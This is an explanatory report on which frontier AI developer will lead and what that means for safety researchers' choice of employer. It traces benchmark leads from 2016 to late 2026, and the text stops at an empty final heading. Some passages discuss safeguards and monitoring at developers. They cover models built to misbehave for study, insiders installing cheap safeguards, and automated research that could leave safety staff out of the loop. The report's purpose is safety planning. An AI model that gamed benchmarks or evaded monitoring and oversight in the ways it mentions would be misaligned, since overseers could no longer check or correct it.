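# Predicting which AI developer will lead, and what it costs safety researchers to back the wrong one

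## Why a safety researcher's choice of employer is a bet on who will lead

A few companies, known as frontier developers, train general-purpose AI models that are among the most capable of their time. They compete to build systems that write software, do scientific work and increasingly help design their successors. They also employ safety researchers, people whose main work is preventing severe harm from advanced AI, especially from AI that acts against human intentions. Other safety researchers work at non-profits, universities and government institutes.

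Most people in the industry choose between these companies on pay, colleagues and subject. A safety researcher who expects AI progress to speed up abruptly must also predict which company will lead. If one company will make the critical decisions within a few weeks or months, a job at any other may turn out to be worth much less, and the researcher has to choose before anyone knows which company it will be. "Leader" here means the developer whose best model ranks first on a stated measure at a stated date. Different measures rank developers differently, so the prediction also depends on which measure is used.

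### The developers

Google DeepMind is the oldest of them. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010. Google bought it in 2014 and merged it with an in-house AI group in 2023. It belongs to Google's parent, Alphabet, and makes the Gemini models. TMTPost's August 2026 overview of the big American developers, *四位掌权者，四种命运* ("Four rulers, four fates"), described Google as maintaining its position because of Gemini.

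OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, began in 2015 as a nonprofit and added a for-profit business in 2019. A nonprofit foundation still controls that business, according to OpenAI's *Built to benefit everyone*, and Microsoft owns about 27 percent of it, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI restructures under new foundation, Microsoft takes 27 percent stake*. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, in 2021. Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq exchange on November 19, 2026 and raised $81.3 billion in the largest initial public offering in history, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). A week later, Parekh (2026) called the frontier "a two-horse race" in *AI*, a scoreboard of the two companies. It showed their best public models tied at about 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a composite score that the research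 group Epoch AI fits jointly across many benchmarks.

Elon Musk founded xAI, the maker of Grok, in 2023, and it has been part of his rocket company SpaceX since February 2026. In July 2026 Musk said that no company, including xAI, had released a model as good as Anthropic's Mythos and Fable (Zimmermann, 2026, *Elon Musk admits rival Anthropic is AI front-runner*). Meta, the owner of Facebook, has run an AI laboratory since 2013 and became known for Llama, a family of models that anyone could download. In mid-2024 observers commonly counted Meta among the top four developers, but Parekh does not include it in the race of late 2026.

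The main Chinese labs include DeepSeek, Alibaba, Z.ai and Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* estimates that China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. On Epoch AI's index of hacking and other cyber skills, the best model with freely downloadable weights is Z.ai's GLM-5.3, which matches the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. This gap covers only one skill, but it is too small to rule out the Chinese labs. Still, most of the debate about where safety researchers should work concerns the American and British offices of the other companies.

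### What safety staff do

Much technical safety work is experimental. *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety*, a post by a researcher about to join a developer's safety team, describes several kinds. Some staff test whether a new model could contribute to specific dangers and whether the safeguards against them hold, under written company policies that tie safeguards to a model's abilities. Others build "model organisms", models that misbehave by design, to test remedies on. Researchers in scalable oversight look for ways people can supervise models that outperform them. Interpretability researchers try to work out what happens inside the network when a model produces an answer.

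Some safety work happens outside the laboratory. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith moved to Anthropic in November 2025 to help write the document that sets out the character and values Claude should have. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, he concedes that most of the danger may come from models that disobey such a document, but thinks its content could still matter in ways nobody has foreseen.

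A developer's safety researchers put their results to use in two ways. They publish methods that other developers can adopt, and they take part in their employer's decisions about whether to release a model, which tests to run first, and how to monitor it. The case for working at the right company depends mostly on those decisions, because researchers who work elsewhere have no part in them.

### What a fast takeoff is

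A fast takeoff is a jump from roughly human-level to far superhuman AI within weeks or months, driven by AI doing AI research, with each improvement shortening the wait for the next. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on takeoff speeds* gives the example of a coding assistant that does 1 percent of the work of creating a new AI. Better systems might do 2, 5 or 50 percent, and one that can do anything a human can would do all of it, faster than people and in millions of copies.

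As a rough calculation, suppose AI does a fraction *f* of the research in negligible time while humans do the rest at their old pace. Research then runs 1/(1 − *f*) times as fast as before. The speed-up is barely noticeable when AI does 1 percent of the research, twofold at 50 percent, and twentyfold at 95 percent. Near 100 percent, human labor no longer limits the pace, but other things still do, such as the supply of computing power and the time that experiments take. Most of the speed-up therefore comes late, so a developer could be far along in automating its research without much outward sign of it.

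The early part of the loop already exists. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at list prices, had recently been doubling about every month. Spending is a poor guide to *f*, since a researcher can spend heavily on help with the easy parts of a job. The finding also doesn't show whether a takeoff would take weeks or years.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom reserved "fast" for takeoffs lasting minutes, hours or days and called a takeoff of months or years "moderate", so the definition above overlaps both. The end point can also be disputed, because some writers care less about when AI becomes vastly superhuman than about when one developer's system becomes strong enough to stop any rival from deploying its own, which could happen sooner.

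### The argument

The claim that a choice of employer is a bet has four premises.

1. In a fast takeoff, people inside the leading developer make the decisions that matter most.
2. People who already work there can affect those decisions more than people outside.
3. Once a takeoff begins, there is little time to move.
4. Nobody can know in advance which developer will lead when it begins.

It follows that many safety researchers will be in the wrong place. A little arithmetic puts a floor under "many". Let *p* be each developer's chance of leading at the start of the takeoff, and *s* the share of safety researchers who work there. The expected share at the right company is the sum of *p* × *s* over all developers, and that sum can never exceed the largest *p*. If the favourite has a 50 percent chance, the expected share in the wrong place is at least half, even if every researcher joins the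 favourite. (In that extreme case either everyone is in the right place or no one is.)

Premise 1 is about decisions such as whether to let a new model run research without close supervision, how much computing power to use to monitor it, and when to stop. These decisions concern internal models, which a developer uses but has not released. OpenAI had one in November 2026. Parekh reads its score as about 0.73 on OpenAI's own measure of text-prediction error (lower is better), against 0.76 for the best model OpenAI sells. Outsiders know only what the company publishes about such a model or what somebody leaks.

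Governments might make some of these decisions instead of the companies. Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, points to a White House plan to vet frontier models before wide release and a proposal from Hassabis for a standards body that would test them. But a check at release would come late if the company had already used the model for months to speed up its own research.

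One argument for premise 2 is that a company is more likely to use work done by its own researchers. For outside work to change a powerful model, somebody at the company has to read it, decide it is worth changing their plans for, and use it. *Reasons for and against* contrasts this with the position of an insider, whose managers have the job of taking useful work to the people who decide. This difference matters more when time is short. Insiders can also experiment on unreleased models.

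*Ten people on the inside*, an essay by a researcher at Redwood Research, which studies how to use AI systems safely even when they may be untrustworthy, considers what ten worried employees could do at a developer that is in a hurry and takes the risk of AI turning on its makers lightly. They would have 3 percent of the company's computing power and little political capital. Anything they installed would have to be cheap and not slow their colleagues down, or the company would remove it. The essay still concludes that ten such people are far better than none.

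Several replies to the essay dispute this. One critic expected ten people among a thousand researchers, 1 percent of the headcount, to get nearer 0.3 percent of the computing power, but granted that they could do useful work with it. The same critic thought that almost every useful safeguard would disrupt other people's work, except possibly after-the-fact monitoring of the company's internal AI use. Another reply argues that during a takeoff, once AI does most of the research, a handful of trusted people could run the whole project without the safety staff knowing. This seems the most serious objection, because the automation that makes a takeoff fast would also make the ten employees easy to leave out.

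Recent events also cast doubt on premise 2. Many safety staff, some very senior, left OpenAI in spring 2024 after losing confidence that its leadership would put enough weight on safety. In July 2026 the company merged its safety and research organisations as its head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, departed. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) places this change in a long line of such exits. Insiders may also have influence by leaving. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 with a warning about human extinction, public attention to AI risk surged (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #81*). But someone has to join a company before they can resign from it in this way. *Several promising software engineers have asked me*, a sceptical post about such jobs, expresses some sympathy for keeping people in place who could sound the alarm at a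 critical moment, but also doubt about how well it would work.

Someone who rejects premise 1 or premise 2 has little reason to care who leads when choosing a job. A wrong guess matters only to those who accept both, so both are assumed from here on. The premises about time and foresight can be tested, and accepting a job is a bet only if both hold. If people could move quickly enough, a researcher could wait to see who was in front and then go there. If the leader were predictable, the researcher could join it now.

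### If takeoff is slow

If the same change instead takes several years, developers a few months behind the leader have time to build systems nearly as powerful, and several companies run dangerous models at once. *Ten people on the inside* distinguishes an "irresponsible leader" from "some irresponsible equals". Among equals, a careless company in third place can cause a catastrophe by itself, so the essay advises staff at such a company to concentrate on keeping it from doing harm. If a single leader is far ahead, the essay suggests that safety-minded people at the lagging companies consider work that the leader can adopt.

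A slow takeoff also gives people time to correct a mistake. A researcher who joined the wrong developer in January might realize it by summer and could be doing useful work at another by the following winter. If the whole takeoff lasts ten weeks, that researcher may not have started the new job before it ends. A short takeoff also leaves less time for published research to spread, since other developers have to notice a method, trust it and build it in.

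### Three offers in December 2026

A researcher who specialises in monitoring AI agents might hold offers from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and think a fast takeoff could begin in 2028. Anthropic and OpenAI are tied on the ECI. Their valuations are also close, with Parekh putting OpenAI at $1.25 trillion in its last private funding round and Anthropic at about $1.2 trillion on the stock market. Anthropic has the advantage in computing power, as Epoch AI estimates that its spending on it is growing fourfold a year, compared with threefold at OpenAI. But OpenAI has the stronger internal model just described, and she cannot compare it with any model Anthropic is holding back, because each company calculates that measure on its own data. Google designs its own AI chips, and Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the chips shipped by its partner Broadcom doubled between the second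 and third quarters of 2026. Google also supplies those chips to Anthropic.

Her choice also depends on where she would be most useful, which may not be at the company she expects to lead. *Ten people on the inside* argues that one more person adds much less at Anthropic, where many colleagues would already try to put sensible safeguards in place. Carlsmith took seriously the worry that Anthropic was absorbing too much of the field's talent, but he joined because the particular job there suited him better. At OpenAI she would join a safety effort that the company reorganised only five months ago.

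Suppose a safety researcher gives Anthropic and OpenAI a 40 percent chance each of leading in 2028, Google DeepMind 20 percent, and xAI, Meta and the Chinese labs no chance. Whichever of the three she joins, she is more likely than not to be at the wrong company when the takeoff starts. The chance of that is 60 percent if she joins Anthropic or OpenAI, and 80 percent if she joins Google DeepMind.

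## What it means for a developer to lead

Odds on who will lead in 2028 mean little until the person giving them says what would settle the question. In late November 2026, Google came first in one well-known ranking of AI models and Anthropic in another, while Anthropic and OpenAI tied in a third. All three rankings covered only models that the companies had let outsiders test. People who discuss the race use "leading" in at least five senses:

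- having the best released model on a composite index, which combines many tests into one score
- having the model that users prefer in blind votes
- having the most computing power
- having the best internal model, whether or not anyone outside the company can use it
- having AI do the largest share of the company's own AI research

A fast takeoff would depend mostly on internal models and automated research. Almost all the public data is about released models and computing power.

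### Composite indexes

A single benchmark stops being useful once the best models get nearly everything right. Epoch AI built the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) to compare models over longer periods than one benchmark allows. It combines results from more than 50 benchmarks to estimate both how capable each model is and how hard each benchmark is. A benchmark's estimated difficulty goes up if models that do well elsewhere do badly on it.

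The expected score on each benchmark follows an S-shaped curve. In simplified form,

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

where *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and *a* is the steepness of the curve. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50 percent. Suppose *a* is 0.15 and two models have capabilities of 150 and 155. On a benchmark of difficulty 150 they would score 50 and 68 percent. On an easy one of difficulty 130 they would score 95 and 98 percent, and a few badly worded questions could hide the difference. This is why hard benchmarks reveal more about the best models.

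The units are arbitrary. Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) at 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150. A model needs results on at least four benchmarks to get a score.

Some of those results come from the developers, who can choose to publish only the flattering ones. Epoch AI also runs its own tests and collects results from independent leaderboards, which include both good and bad scores. This reduces the effect of cherry-picking, but it doesn't help when a developer trains a model to do well on particular benchmarks. Epoch AI sees some evidence that makers of freely downloadable models do this more. If so, those models are further behind than their scores suggest.

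Epoch AI refits its whole index when it adds a model or benchmark, so old scores can shift. In an analysis that ran to June 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro led Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 by 161.29 to 161.00. In data from September 1, Fable 5 led by 162.48 to 161.71, so the answer to who led in mid-June depends on when you look it up.

Both differences are much smaller than the uncertainty. The 90 percent interval in the September data runs from 159.3 to 165.8 for Fable 5 and from 159.0 to 164.9 for GPT-5.5 Pro. If the errors in the two scores were independent, the chance that Fable 5 is the more capable model would be about 60 percent. Some of the error probably affects both models alike, which would make the order a little more certain, but it still makes more sense to call this a tie. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 were also within a point and a half of the top, so neither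 company had a clear lead on the ECI that summer.

The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis calculates its Intelligence Index as a weighted average of nine evaluations, with knowledge work, coding, science and general ability each counting for a quarter. The firm chooses these weights, so the ranking partly reflects its view of what matters. Models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google grade one of the evaluations, a set of long office projects. The firm uses all three to limit bias toward any one company's models.

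The choice of weights matters most when the top scores are close. In September 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied at 53 under an earlier version of the index. Artificial Analysis found GPT-6 Astra better at working in a computer terminal and automating business tasks, and Fable 5.1 better at office projects and scientific programming. Slightly different weights could have put either one first. Scores from different versions of the index also aren't comparable. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 53 in September and 50 under the new version a month later.

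### Blind votes

Arena is a website that shows users two answers from unnamed models and asks which is better. It turns the votes into ratings like those in chess, where a 400-point advantage means odds of ten to one. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon ranked first for text on November 24 with 1,539 points, according to DeFi Rate's *Google leads the race for November's best AI model*. Two other Google models followed with 1,528 and 1,523. With an 11-point lead, Carbon would win only about 52 of every 100 votes against the second-place model, leaving out ties.

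Arena's ratings depend on what users ask and what they like. Users tend to favor long, neatly formatted answers, so Arena also offers a ranking with "style control", which statistically corrects for this preference. Arena leaves some models tied, so people who need a single winner have to add their own rules. One betting market that settles bets using Arena takes the ranking without style control and, as a last resort, breaks ties by the alphabetical order of the companies' names.

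Votes are a reasonable guide to which chatbot people enjoy using. But a voter reading two answers can't easily check a week of machine-learning experiments, so votes don't reliably show which model could run them. The ECI leaves out vote-based ratings because its method needs scores between 0 and 1.

### Autumn 2026

At the start of September 2026, Google seemed to be falling behind. Fortune (2026) reported that Google's best model ranked tenth on the Artificial Analysis index and that its next flagship, due in June, still hadn't been released. On September 30, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) ranked Google among the top three developers again, with a model that scored 12 points higher than its previous best, and four weeks later Google was first.

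| Date in 2026 | Measure | First place |
|---|---|---|
| October 28 | Artificial Analysis index | Google (Gemini 4 Carbon, 59) |
| October 31 | Arena, text | Google |
| November 18 | Artificial Analysis index | Anthropic (Claude Fable 5.2, 65) |
| November 24 | Arena, text | Google (Gemini 4 Carbon, 1,539) |
| Late November | ECI | Anthropic and OpenAI, tied at about 174 |

The ECI figure is Parekh's. The Arena result for October 31 comes from DeFi Rate's record of how the betting markets settled.

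Google's October lead was narrow. According to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), Carbon had the top score in four of the nine evaluations. It was three points behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 on Artificial Analysis' separate index of coding agents. On long office projects, it also trailed models from xAI, Meta and Moonshot AI, none of which was considered the leader. Most people couldn't use Carbon yet. *Google Unveils Gemini 4 Carbon, Tops AI Intelligence Ranking* (Levytam, 2026) reported that access went first to selected cyber defenders.

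By mid-November Anthropic had taken the lead on the index with Fable 5.2. Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) placed OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second and Google's newest model third, with 61 points. Yet Google kept first place on Arena. One likely reason is that the models differ more on some kinds of work than on others. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, judged that Fable 5.2 was not much better than Opus 5.5 for most purposes and that people should use it for hard, complex or long tasks. Someone voting on an everyday question might never see the difference. Fable 5.2 was also only a few weeks old, which may matter because Arena can't rate a model until enough people have voted on it.

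These rankings also leave out cost. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* reports that the model cost $26.54 and took 44 minutes per task on the index. Gemini 4 Neon, which scored four points lower, cost $6.44 and took about 21 minutes. A developer doesn't pay list prices for its own model, but its supply of chips is limited. If it wants thousands of copies working on research at once, a slightly weaker model that needs much less computing power might get more done.

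### Computing power

Outsiders can estimate a developer's computing power more easily than its ability, because chips and data centers are hard to hide and companies report some of their spending. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. In the same quarter, Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of the AI chips it makes with Google. Together, those chips had the computing power of 2 million H100s, the Nvidia chip usually used as the unit of computing power.

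It's less clear whose computing power this is. Google also supplies these chips to Anthropic, so counting chips by who designs or owns them will favor Google more than counting them by who uses them. Every developer also uses some of its computing power to serve customers, leaving less for training and experiments.

Having the most computing power doesn't guarantee having the best model. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, a month before OpenAI released GPT-5. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took about 5 × 10^26 arithmetic operations, roughly seven and a half times as many as GPT-5, though it labels both estimates speculative. Grok 4 scored 147 on the ECI against 150 for GPT-5, and it never took first place. Computing power may matter more for how long a developer keeps the lead than for which developer leads on a given day.

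### Models that customers cannot use

In April 2026 Anthropic gave its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, only to selected organizations that would use it to secure their software, citing a leap in the model's hacking ability. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) found that the model's ability to exploit software flaws was about seven months ahead of the trend, but that its practical advantage in finding them was unclear.

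On the ECI, OpenAI led throughout that spring, first with GPT-5.4 Pro and then with GPT-5.5 Pro. Epoch AI's data includes an early version of Mythos Preview without a score. In June Anthropic released Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public. If Mythos Preview was about as capable as Fable 5, it would have been almost four points ahead of GPT-5.4 Pro, the best released model until April 23. Epoch AI found that the best scores have been rising by about 14 points a year, so four points is a little over three months of progress. If the two Anthropic models were about equally capable, Anthropic had the best model for part of April and the ECI ranked the wrong company first.

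On June 12, the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). These were presumably Fable 5 and its restricted counterpart Mythos 5, both only three days old. For those 19 days, a customer who wanted the best available model would have gone to OpenAI, but Anthropic still had its models and knew how to make them. Epoch AI's record of who led doesn't reflect such interruptions, because it counts a model's lead from its release until the release of a better one. Someone worried about a takeoff would mainly need to know whether Anthropic's own researchers could still work with the models.

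Ordinary delays before release can have the same effect. OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024 and released it on April 16, 2025. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro took first place on the ECI in late March and lost it to o3 about three weeks later. OpenAI already had a version of o3 when Google took the lead, but it may have improved the model before release, so it isn't certain that the earlier version was better than Gemini 2.5 Pro.

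Outsiders knew about o3 because OpenAI had announced it, but they knew much less about Gemini 4. In July 2026, 9to5Google quoted Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, as very excited by its internal progress, but this was weak evidence because chief executives usually say they are excited. The site expected a launch in November or December, based on Google's past releases. The first Gemini 4 model came out on September 30, less than four weeks after Google had been in tenth place, so Google can't have been as far behind in early September as its released models made it look.

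### What matters in a fast takeoff

In a fast takeoff, the decisions that safety researchers hope to influence would mostly be about internal models. First place in a public ranking is some evidence of what a company had a few months earlier, but if the whole takeoff lasts ten weeks, that evidence could arrive after it is over.

The share of research that AI does could matter even more than who has the best model. Suppose one developer has a lead of three months, measured at the pace of research without AI. If AI does half of its research, it moves at about twice that pace, by the rough rule 1/(1 − *f*), where *f* is the share of research AI does. A rival whose AI does 80 percent of the research moves at five times that pace and closes the gap in one month. Shortages of computing power would slow both down, but a researcher who chose the company with the better model could still be at the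 wrong one within weeks.

Outsiders can see very little of this. The score of OpenAI's internal model and its researchers' spending on coding agents are clues, but they don't show how OpenAI compares with Anthropic or Google. Even people inside a company would struggle to measure AI's share of the research. If a researcher picks the experiment and an agent writes the code, runs it and drafts the report, it isn't obvious how much of the work the AI has done. Companies also have reasons to exaggerate to investors and to disclose little to rivals and regulators.

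Public rankings could become less reliable just as a takeoff begins. Serving a model to customers uses chips that a developer could otherwise use for its own research. The more useful its best model becomes for that research, the more reason the developer has to delay releasing it. The leading developer might then stop releasing its best models and fall in the rankings while its real lead grows.

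## How often the lead changed hands from 2016 to 2026

On the ECI, first place passed from one company to another nine times between March 2023 and June 2026, and at least once more that autumn. The index has no scores for models released before 2023. For earlier years, we can only compare developers on particular tasks, and the leader varies by task.

### 2016 to 2022

In March 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, by four games to one. Many experts had thought this was ten years away. Facebook also had a Go program, but it played about as well as a strong amateur. A safety researcher choosing a developer to back that spring would probably have chosen DeepMind. But AlphaGo could only play Go, and a lead in board games was a poor guide to who would lead in language.

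The next big advance came from a different part of Google, where eight researchers published *Attention Is All You Need* in June 2017. The paper introduced the Transformer, a neural network design that compares all the words in a passage with one another at once, whereas earlier designs mostly read them in order. In translation tests, it beat the best existing systems and took much less computing power to train. Google had published the method, so anyone could use it. OpenAI built its first GPT model on it a year later, and nearly every leading language model since has used some form of it.

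In 2018 researchers began using GLUE, a shared test of language understanding with nine tasks, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another. OpenAI's GPT, from June of that year, scored 72.8, and Google's BERT scored 80.5 in October, so on this measure the lead changed hands within four months. Microsoft, Facebook and Baidu each held the top score for a while in 2019. Few people remember those leads, because the field soon moved on to a different kind of model.

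OpenAI was already building that kind of model. BERT learned by filling in missing words and then needed extra training for each task. GPT-2, which OpenAI announced in February 2019, continued whatever text a user gave it. GPT-3 followed in May 2020. It had 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network), about ten times as many as any earlier model of its type. It could pick up a new task from a few examples in the prompt.

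In hindsight, OpenAI's GPT-3 was the most important language model of 2020. But it scored about 72 on SuperGLUE, the harder test that had replaced GLUE, while Google's T5, which had the advantage of being trained on the test's tasks, scored about 89. Someone ranking the two companies would have put Google first if they wanted a model for a known task and OpenAI first if they wanted one that could handle new tasks.

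Meanwhile, DeepMind had moved from games to science. In November 2020 its AlphaFold 2 won a long-running contest to predict the shapes of proteins, by such a wide margin that one of the organizers called the problem solved in some sense. The work later won Demis Hassabis and John Jumper a share of a Nobel Prize. There is no common scale for comparing AlphaFold 2 with GPT-3.

Google's PaLM, from April 2022, had 540 billion parameters and beat earlier large models on 28 of 29 standard English-language tasks. By October a version with further training scored 75 percent on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT, scored 70 percent. Google may well have still had the better model when OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, but it seemed to have fallen behind because the public couldn't use PaLM. Many people date OpenAI's lead from that month.

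The number of lead changes in these years therefore depends on how they are counted. If Google and DeepMind count as one company, a reasonable list has Google leading until GPT-3, then OpenAI, then Google again with PaLM, then OpenAI again with ChatGPT, which makes three changes. Leaving out PaLM because it was unreleased reduces the count to one. Counting DeepMind separately and treating every famous system as a change of leader raises it to five.

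A safety researcher has good reason to count DeepMind separately from Google's other AI groups. They had the same owner, but DeepMind ran its own research until the 2023 merger, so a safety researcher there in 2018 would have had little say over BERT.

Epoch AI has provisional index scores for some of these older models. It considers the scores very uncertain, but based on them it thinks none of the models is likely to have led for long.

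### Anthropic's rise

Anthropic didn't exist in 2020, so nobody choosing an employer that year could have picked it. It started in 2021 without a model or product, though several of its founders had worked on GPT-3. By the summer of 2022 the company had a working chatbot, which it held back partly to avoid speeding up the AI race. It released Claude on March 14, 2023, the same day OpenAI released GPT-4.

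GPT-4 was far ahead, with a score of 126.2 in Epoch AI's September 2026 data. Anthropic's best-scoring model of 2023, an August version of Claude Instant, scores 121.1, and Google's PaLM 2 scores 114.7. The best models' scores rose about six points a year in that period, so Anthropic was roughly ten months behind and Google almost two years.

Claude 3 Opus took first place on February 29, 2024, about three years after Anthropic's founding. Its score was only 0.3 points above GPT-4's, and OpenAI retook the lead 40 days later. Anthropic led again from June to September with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Its next lead came 21 months later, with Claude Fable 5 in June 2026.

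A list of odds that covers only established companies leaves out newcomers that could rise as Anthropic did. Thinking Machines, which OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati founded in 2025, is one candidate. One of the models it released in July 2026 scores 150 on the ECI, matching GPT-5, which came out eleven months earlier. But the leaders had reached 162 by then, and catching up costs much more now than it did in 2021.

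### Google's recovery

Google led the ECI twice in 2025, for 16 days with Gemini 2.5 Pro and for 23 days with Gemini 3 Pro. In February 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro came within two points of first place. Between then and the end of August, every new Google model in the data came from its smaller and cheaper lines. Google fell further behind as OpenAI and Anthropic kept releasing flagships.

Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give scores from late October that show how far Google had fallen behind and how quickly it closed most of the gap. Its best model in early September, Gemini 3.8 Flash, scored 157, against 169 for GPT-6 Astra. The best scores have risen by about 14 points a year since late 2024, when reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, arrived. The 12-point gap was therefore around ten months of progress. Gemini 4 Argon, which Google released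 to partners on September 30 and to the public on October 13, scored 166, reducing the gap to 3 points, or about two and a half months.

The recovery was even more abrupt on another index, Artificial Analysis (2026), where Anthropic and OpenAI models held the top five places on October 27. Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58 points, and Argon was sixth with 50. The next day Google announced Gemini 4 Carbon, which took first place by a point.

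Google led that index for twelve days, counting from Carbon's announcement. *Anthropic launches Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 with science, coding upgrades* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5.2, which overtook Carbon, on November 9. *Google Gemini 4 Carbon is now publicly available* (Franzen, 2026) dates Carbon's general release to November 10, so Carbon never led among models that ordinary customers could use.

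### OpenAI and Anthropic since June 2026

Fable 5 gave Anthropic first place on the ECI on June 9, and OpenAI took it back in early September with GPT-6 Astra. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives Astra 166, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 164 and OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol 162. The exact day is a little unclear because OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a release first to a limited set of organizations and then to paying users over the following days. The date used below is September 3, when Artificial Analysis published *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026).

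Astra's lead depended on which tests were counted. Fable 5.1 led 167 to 164 on a version of the ECI that covers only software engineering, and by five points on the Artificial Analysis index as of September 3. A researcher who thinks coding ability matters most for automating AI research could reasonably say that Anthropic never lost the lead that month.

By October 23, Opus 5.5 had caught up with Astra, and both scored 169. Astra's score had risen three points since Lee's article, presumably because Epoch AI had refitted the index with new results. Both companies released successors in November, and Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, places those two models at the top of the ECI. Parekh listed them as tied in late November.

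### The full sequence

The table is calculated from Epoch AI's data of September 1, 2026, which lists reasoning models and earlier models separately. The first ten rows come from merging the two lists and keeping each model that, on release, beat every earlier one. The end of the tenth row and the last two rows use the later scores just described.

| First day in front | Leader on the ECI | Models | Days |
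|---|---|---|---|
| March 14, 2023 | OpenAI | GPT-4 | 352 |
| February 29, 2024 | Anthropic | Claude 3 Opus | 40 |
| April 9, 2024 | OpenAI | GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o | 72 |
| June 20, 2024 | Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84 |
| September 12, 2024 | OpenAI | o1-mini, o1 | 200 |
| March 31, 2025 | Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 16 |
| April 16, 2025 | OpenAI | o3, o3-pro, GPT-5, GPT-5 Pro | 216 |
| November 18, 2025 | Google | Gemini 3 Pro | 23 |
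| December 11, 2025 | OpenAI | GPT-5.2 Pro, GPT-5.3 Codex, GPT-5.4 Pro, GPT-5.5 Pro | 180 |
| June 9, 2026 | Anthropic | Claude Fable 5, probably then Fable 5.1 | about 86 |
| About September 3, 2026 | OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | at most about 50 |
| By October 23, 2026 | Anthropic and OpenAI, level | Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, then Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra | still level in late November |

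Only three companies led during the 1,183 days from GPT-4's release to June 9, 2026. OpenAI led on 1,020 of those days (86 percent), Anthropic on 124 (10 percent) and Google on 39 (3 percent).

GPT-4's first year makes up a large part of OpenAI's total. Without it, OpenAI still led on 80 percent of the days.

The figures are less exact after September 3. The scores are rounded, so they don't show whether Opus 5.5 slightly passed Astra or only matched it. Either Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra may have led alone for some days before the other came out, and Carbon could conceivably have led between its announcement and the launch of Fable 5.2. These uncertainties affect only 93 of the 1,362 days up to December 5. OpenAI's share of the whole period is 75 percent if it led on none of those 93 days and 82 percent if it led on all of them.

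The lead was more evenly split in the past year. Of the 365 days up to December 5, Google led on the first six and Anthropic on about 86 in the summer. OpenAI definitely led on 180 days and on an unknown number of the last 93, so its share is between 49 and 75 percent.

### Seventeen changes or nine

Epoch AI counts models in its own summary of the period. After GPT-4's 352 days in first place, 17 models took the lead up to June 2026 and held it for a median of about seven weeks. The table gives a similar median of 48 days for the 16 later models that had lost the lead by then. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reported Epoch AI's finding and said the lead had "changed hands" 17 times.

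In eight of those 17 cases, the new leader and the old one both came from OpenAI. GPT-4o replaced GPT-4 Turbo, for example, and between April and October 2025 OpenAI beat its own record three times in a row. The other nine changes put a different company in front. Before June 2026, neither Anthropic nor Google had beaten its own leading model. Each time one of them took first place, it lost the lead to OpenAI before it had a better model ready.

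All nine lead changes involved OpenAI. The lead never passed directly between Anthropic and Google. OpenAI lost the lead four times before 2026 and regained it after 40, 84, 16 and 23 days. In 2026, regaining it took about 86 days.

The lead changed often, but OpenAI usually held it. Which of these facts matters depends on what a person has to decide. A business that always wanted the best model would have had to switch about every seven weeks. An employee who stayed at OpenAI throughout would have been at the leading company on 86 percent of days, while one who stayed at Anthropic would have been there on 10 percent of days, all of them in 2024.

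The table includes five of OpenAI's "Pro" models, expensive versions that use more computing power on each answer. (Google uses the same word for its ordinary flagships.) Removing all five does not affect the order of companies or the dates when the lead changed hands. Without them, the closest result is in December 2025, when the standard GPT-5.2 beat Gemini 3 Pro by only a quarter of a point.

Changes in the lead haven't become much more frequent since GPT-4 lost it, but the gaps between competitors have narrowed. Four of the nine changes came in 2024, four in 2025 and one in the first half of 2026, and another followed in September. For much of 2023, GPT-4 was most of a year ahead of its nearest rival. When GPT-5 came out in August 2025, the best model from another company, xAI's Grok 4, was three points behind, which was less than three months of progress at the faster pace of that time.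 With gaps that small, one good release can put a new company first.

### How certain the order is

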